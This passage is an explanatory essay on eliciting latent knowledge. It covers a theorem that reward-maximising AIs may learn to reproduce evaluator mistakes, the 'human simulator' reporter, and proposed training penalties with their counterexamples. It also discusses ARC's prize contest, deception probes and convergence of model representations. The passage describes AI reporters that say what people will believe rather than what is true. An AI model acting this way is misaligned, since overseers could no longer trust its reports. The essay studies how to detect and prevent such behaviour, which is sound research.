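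The second premise is about testing, so it also applies to methods that don't need labels for training. Researchers can train a natural language autoencoder without knowing whether its descriptions are true, but they still need cases with known answers to measure how often the descriptions are true.

Simulations could supply such cases, since whoever builds a simulated vault can look up where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that very realistic simulations are hard to build, and that a reporter which translates honestly in a simulation may not do so in the real world. Developers could train another model to generate more realistic simulations, but they would then need a way to find out what that model knows.

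### A theorem about feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for the third premise. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful.

The paper proves that honesty and truthfulness are equivalent for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, so rewarding true answers would reward honesty in such an AI. In practice, however, the reward comes from an evaluator, who can only compare an answer with their own best guess. The paper also proves two results about AIs that earn as much of this reward as possible.

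- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, the AI will give the answers the evaluator would accept, including the mistaken ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that imitates the evaluator, provided the training method is indifferent between AIs that do equally well.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels a thousand programs as working or faulty. An AI could learn to predict either whether a program works or what the engineer would say about it. Both would earn full reward, and the two predictions would differ only on programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

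The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome can't be ruled out, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that training is no more likely to produce one solution than another, when in practice neural networks learn some solutions more easily than others. If honest translation is easier to learn, ordinary training might produce it most of the time.

In another respect, the result is stronger than the thought experiment requires. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which rules out any ontology mismatch. An AI could therefore learn to imitate its evaluator even if it shared every human concept.

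### Whether reading a model's internals helps

The theorem assumes that the training method doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well, so it doesn't apply to a method that selects AIs based on how they work inside. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback in future work, but they don't show that this would produce an honest AI.

The reporter in the SmartVault reads the predictor's activations and can still turn out to be a human simulator, so reading activations isn't enough by itself. A probe has the same weakness because it learns from human labels. Suppose a model represents both "this statement is true" and "a person would think this statement is true" as directions in its activations. If the labels are all correct, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1.0 with either direction. To choose between the two, researchers need evidence about what the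 directions do in the model, or some other difference that the labels don't capture.

Christiano and colleagues look for such differences in how the two reporters compute their answers. They consider adding a training penalty that would be larger for the human simulator.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might hurt the human simulator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
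| Complexity | It needs a complete model of how people think | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Computation | It repeats a person's reasoning for every question | This may take less computation than translating from a very large predictor |
| Using results from late in the predictor's computation | It needs the finished video, while the diamond's location may be settled earlier | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
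| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor provides | It can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with all the others |
| Inconsistent answers across videos | It reports tampering only when people could see it | It can learn to give false answers that are consistent |

The complexity penalty is an example of a method that could pass its tests on present models and fail on later ones. Suppose it takes a million numbers to specify how a person reasons about the vault. Translating a small predictor's concepts into human terms might take only 100,000, so the penalty favours the direct translator. With a larger predictor whose concepts are less familiar, translation might take ten million. The human simulator would still take a million, because it models the same human reasoning, so the same penalty would now favour the simulator.

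The penalty on late results fails in a less obvious way. A robber might first tamper with the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may need much more computation to work out whether the robber takes it. A reporter penalized for late answers could learn to answer as soon as the predictor has computed what people will believe.

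The breaker's counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues consider some of their own arguments far from conclusive. They are most hopeful about penalties on computation, since the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They leave open whether a well-chosen training set, perhaps combined with consistency checks, could make honest answers the easiest to compute.

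### 197 proposals

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new approaches. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal only had to overcome the counterexamples already published. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the main families of prize-winning proposals.

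One winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up the fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens in the world is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the idea assumes that small changes in the world correspond to small changes in the predictor's activations. If the predictor stored facts as something like sentences, adding a "not" would change the activations slightly and the facts greatly, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly too.

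Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. For a simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest solution. Each new reporter would then need only a small update, and switching to human simulation might be a bigger change than staying honest. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will remain so. The proposal would fail if a predictor began to predict in a fundamentally different way, because the reporter would then need a whole new translator, and a human simulator might be simpler. Developers might see no warning of this in the earlier reporters.

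The contest is decent evidence that a guaranteed solution is hard to find, but much weaker evidence about what would work in practice, because a single possible failure was enough to rule out a proposal.

### Guarantees and ordinary evidence

Christiano and colleagues aim for a method that works however training shapes the model. They fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before there is time to develop another. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. He and his colleagues expect the search to be useful even if it fails, because it shows developers which problems to watch for and gives them alternatives to try.

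A method without a guarantee could still be very valuable if it produced honest reporters for 95% of future models. But the reporters for the other 5% might look exactly like the honest ones on every question people can check, so developers would need some reason besides the test results to think their model was among the 95%.

Experience with current models gives no strong reason to expect a probe to generalise. The linear probe for harmful requests generalised well beyond its training data, but deception probes often failed on new kinds of deception, even though people knew which answers were false. These results suggest that probes can generalise, but that people can't assume they will. They also don't test the hardest case, in which people can't label the data because they no longer know the answer.

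### Natural abstractions

The stronger version of the objection, that methods will probably fail, depends on how much models' concepts differ from human ones. The optimistic view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that most human concepts can be translated briefly and reliably into the concepts of a highly capable AI, because the world makes the same concepts useful to very different minds.

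In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky has described the contents of a language model as very likely "incredibly alien". Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold, but gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks interpretability could provide at best weak correlations that don't generalise well, and better techniques wouldn't make it reliable. People also couldn't depend on an AI to follow instructions, because the AI would lack faithful versions of the concepts in them.

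In a reply to the post, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky himself makes a more specific claim. He accepts that an AI may well have a recognisable concept of an electron, because predicting nature requires one. He expects concepts to do with action to differ more from human ones, and concepts that depend on the AI's own workings to differ most. For example, people find some things easy to understand and others hard, but an AI might have nothing like human effort and so no such concept. He counts human values among the concepts that depend heavily on a mind's own workings.

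The diamond's location is a fact about the outside world, so even on Yudkowsky's view an AI could have a concept of it close to the human one. An intention to deceive or a suspicion of being tested depends much more on what is happening inside the AI. Auditors especially want to detect these states, but human words may describe them least accurately.

Another commenter argues that an AI which predicts people well will represent human values explicitly, because values help explain what people do. This is a good reason to expect some human concepts inside capable models, but it doesn't establish which ones. Suppose people regularly mistake plastic trees for real ones. To predict what they will say, a model needs the concept "looks like a tree to people" at least as much as the concept "tree". Researchers who find a human-like concept in a model may therefore have found one that a human simulator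 would use.

### Do models become more alike as they grow?

The debate about natural abstractions rests mostly on general arguments, but researchers have measured whether networks come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If human concepts also reflect that reality, models might become easier to translate into those concepts as they improve.

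To compare two networks, researchers can show photographs to one and the matching captions to the other. They then ask whether the two treat the same items as similar. A local measure looks only at each item's nearest neighbours. With n items, two unrelated networks will on average share a fraction

k ÷ (n − 1)

of their k nearest neighbours by chance. For 1,001 items and ten neighbours, that is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Global measures instead compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher scores on them without being more alike.

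This happens for two reasons. First, the score that unrelated networks get by chance grows as the number of entries in an activation rises relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often report only the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher by chance.

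Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph has the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure many times. They count only the amount by which a real score exceeds what shuffled data usually produce. After this correction, the upward trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures based on neighbours kept a clear upward trend. As models get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how close those items are.

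*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the negative result for global measures may be due to how the correction handles the best match between layers, which leaves global convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the apparent agreement may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow, and that researchers should look at how models use their representations in tasks.

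The agreement between neighbours supports the idea that networks learn some of the same structure. It is much weaker evidence on whether people will be able to read them, because these studies compare models with each other, not with people. Gröger and colleagues mention that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. People wrote the text and took the photographs, so models may share human categories while they learn mainly from such data, and drift away from them later. Two models that surpass people could also agree about concepts that no person has.

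Nearest neighbours are also a coarse test for the SmartVault problem, because a picture of the diamond and a picture of a perfect fake would be neighbours in almost any model, whether or not the model encoded which was real. A more direct experiment would use facts that the researchers know but an ordinary observer could not see, and measure how complex a translator must be to recover them from models of increasing size. If translators stayed simple as the models improved, that would be evidence against the stronger version of the objection, at least for facts that somebody can still check.
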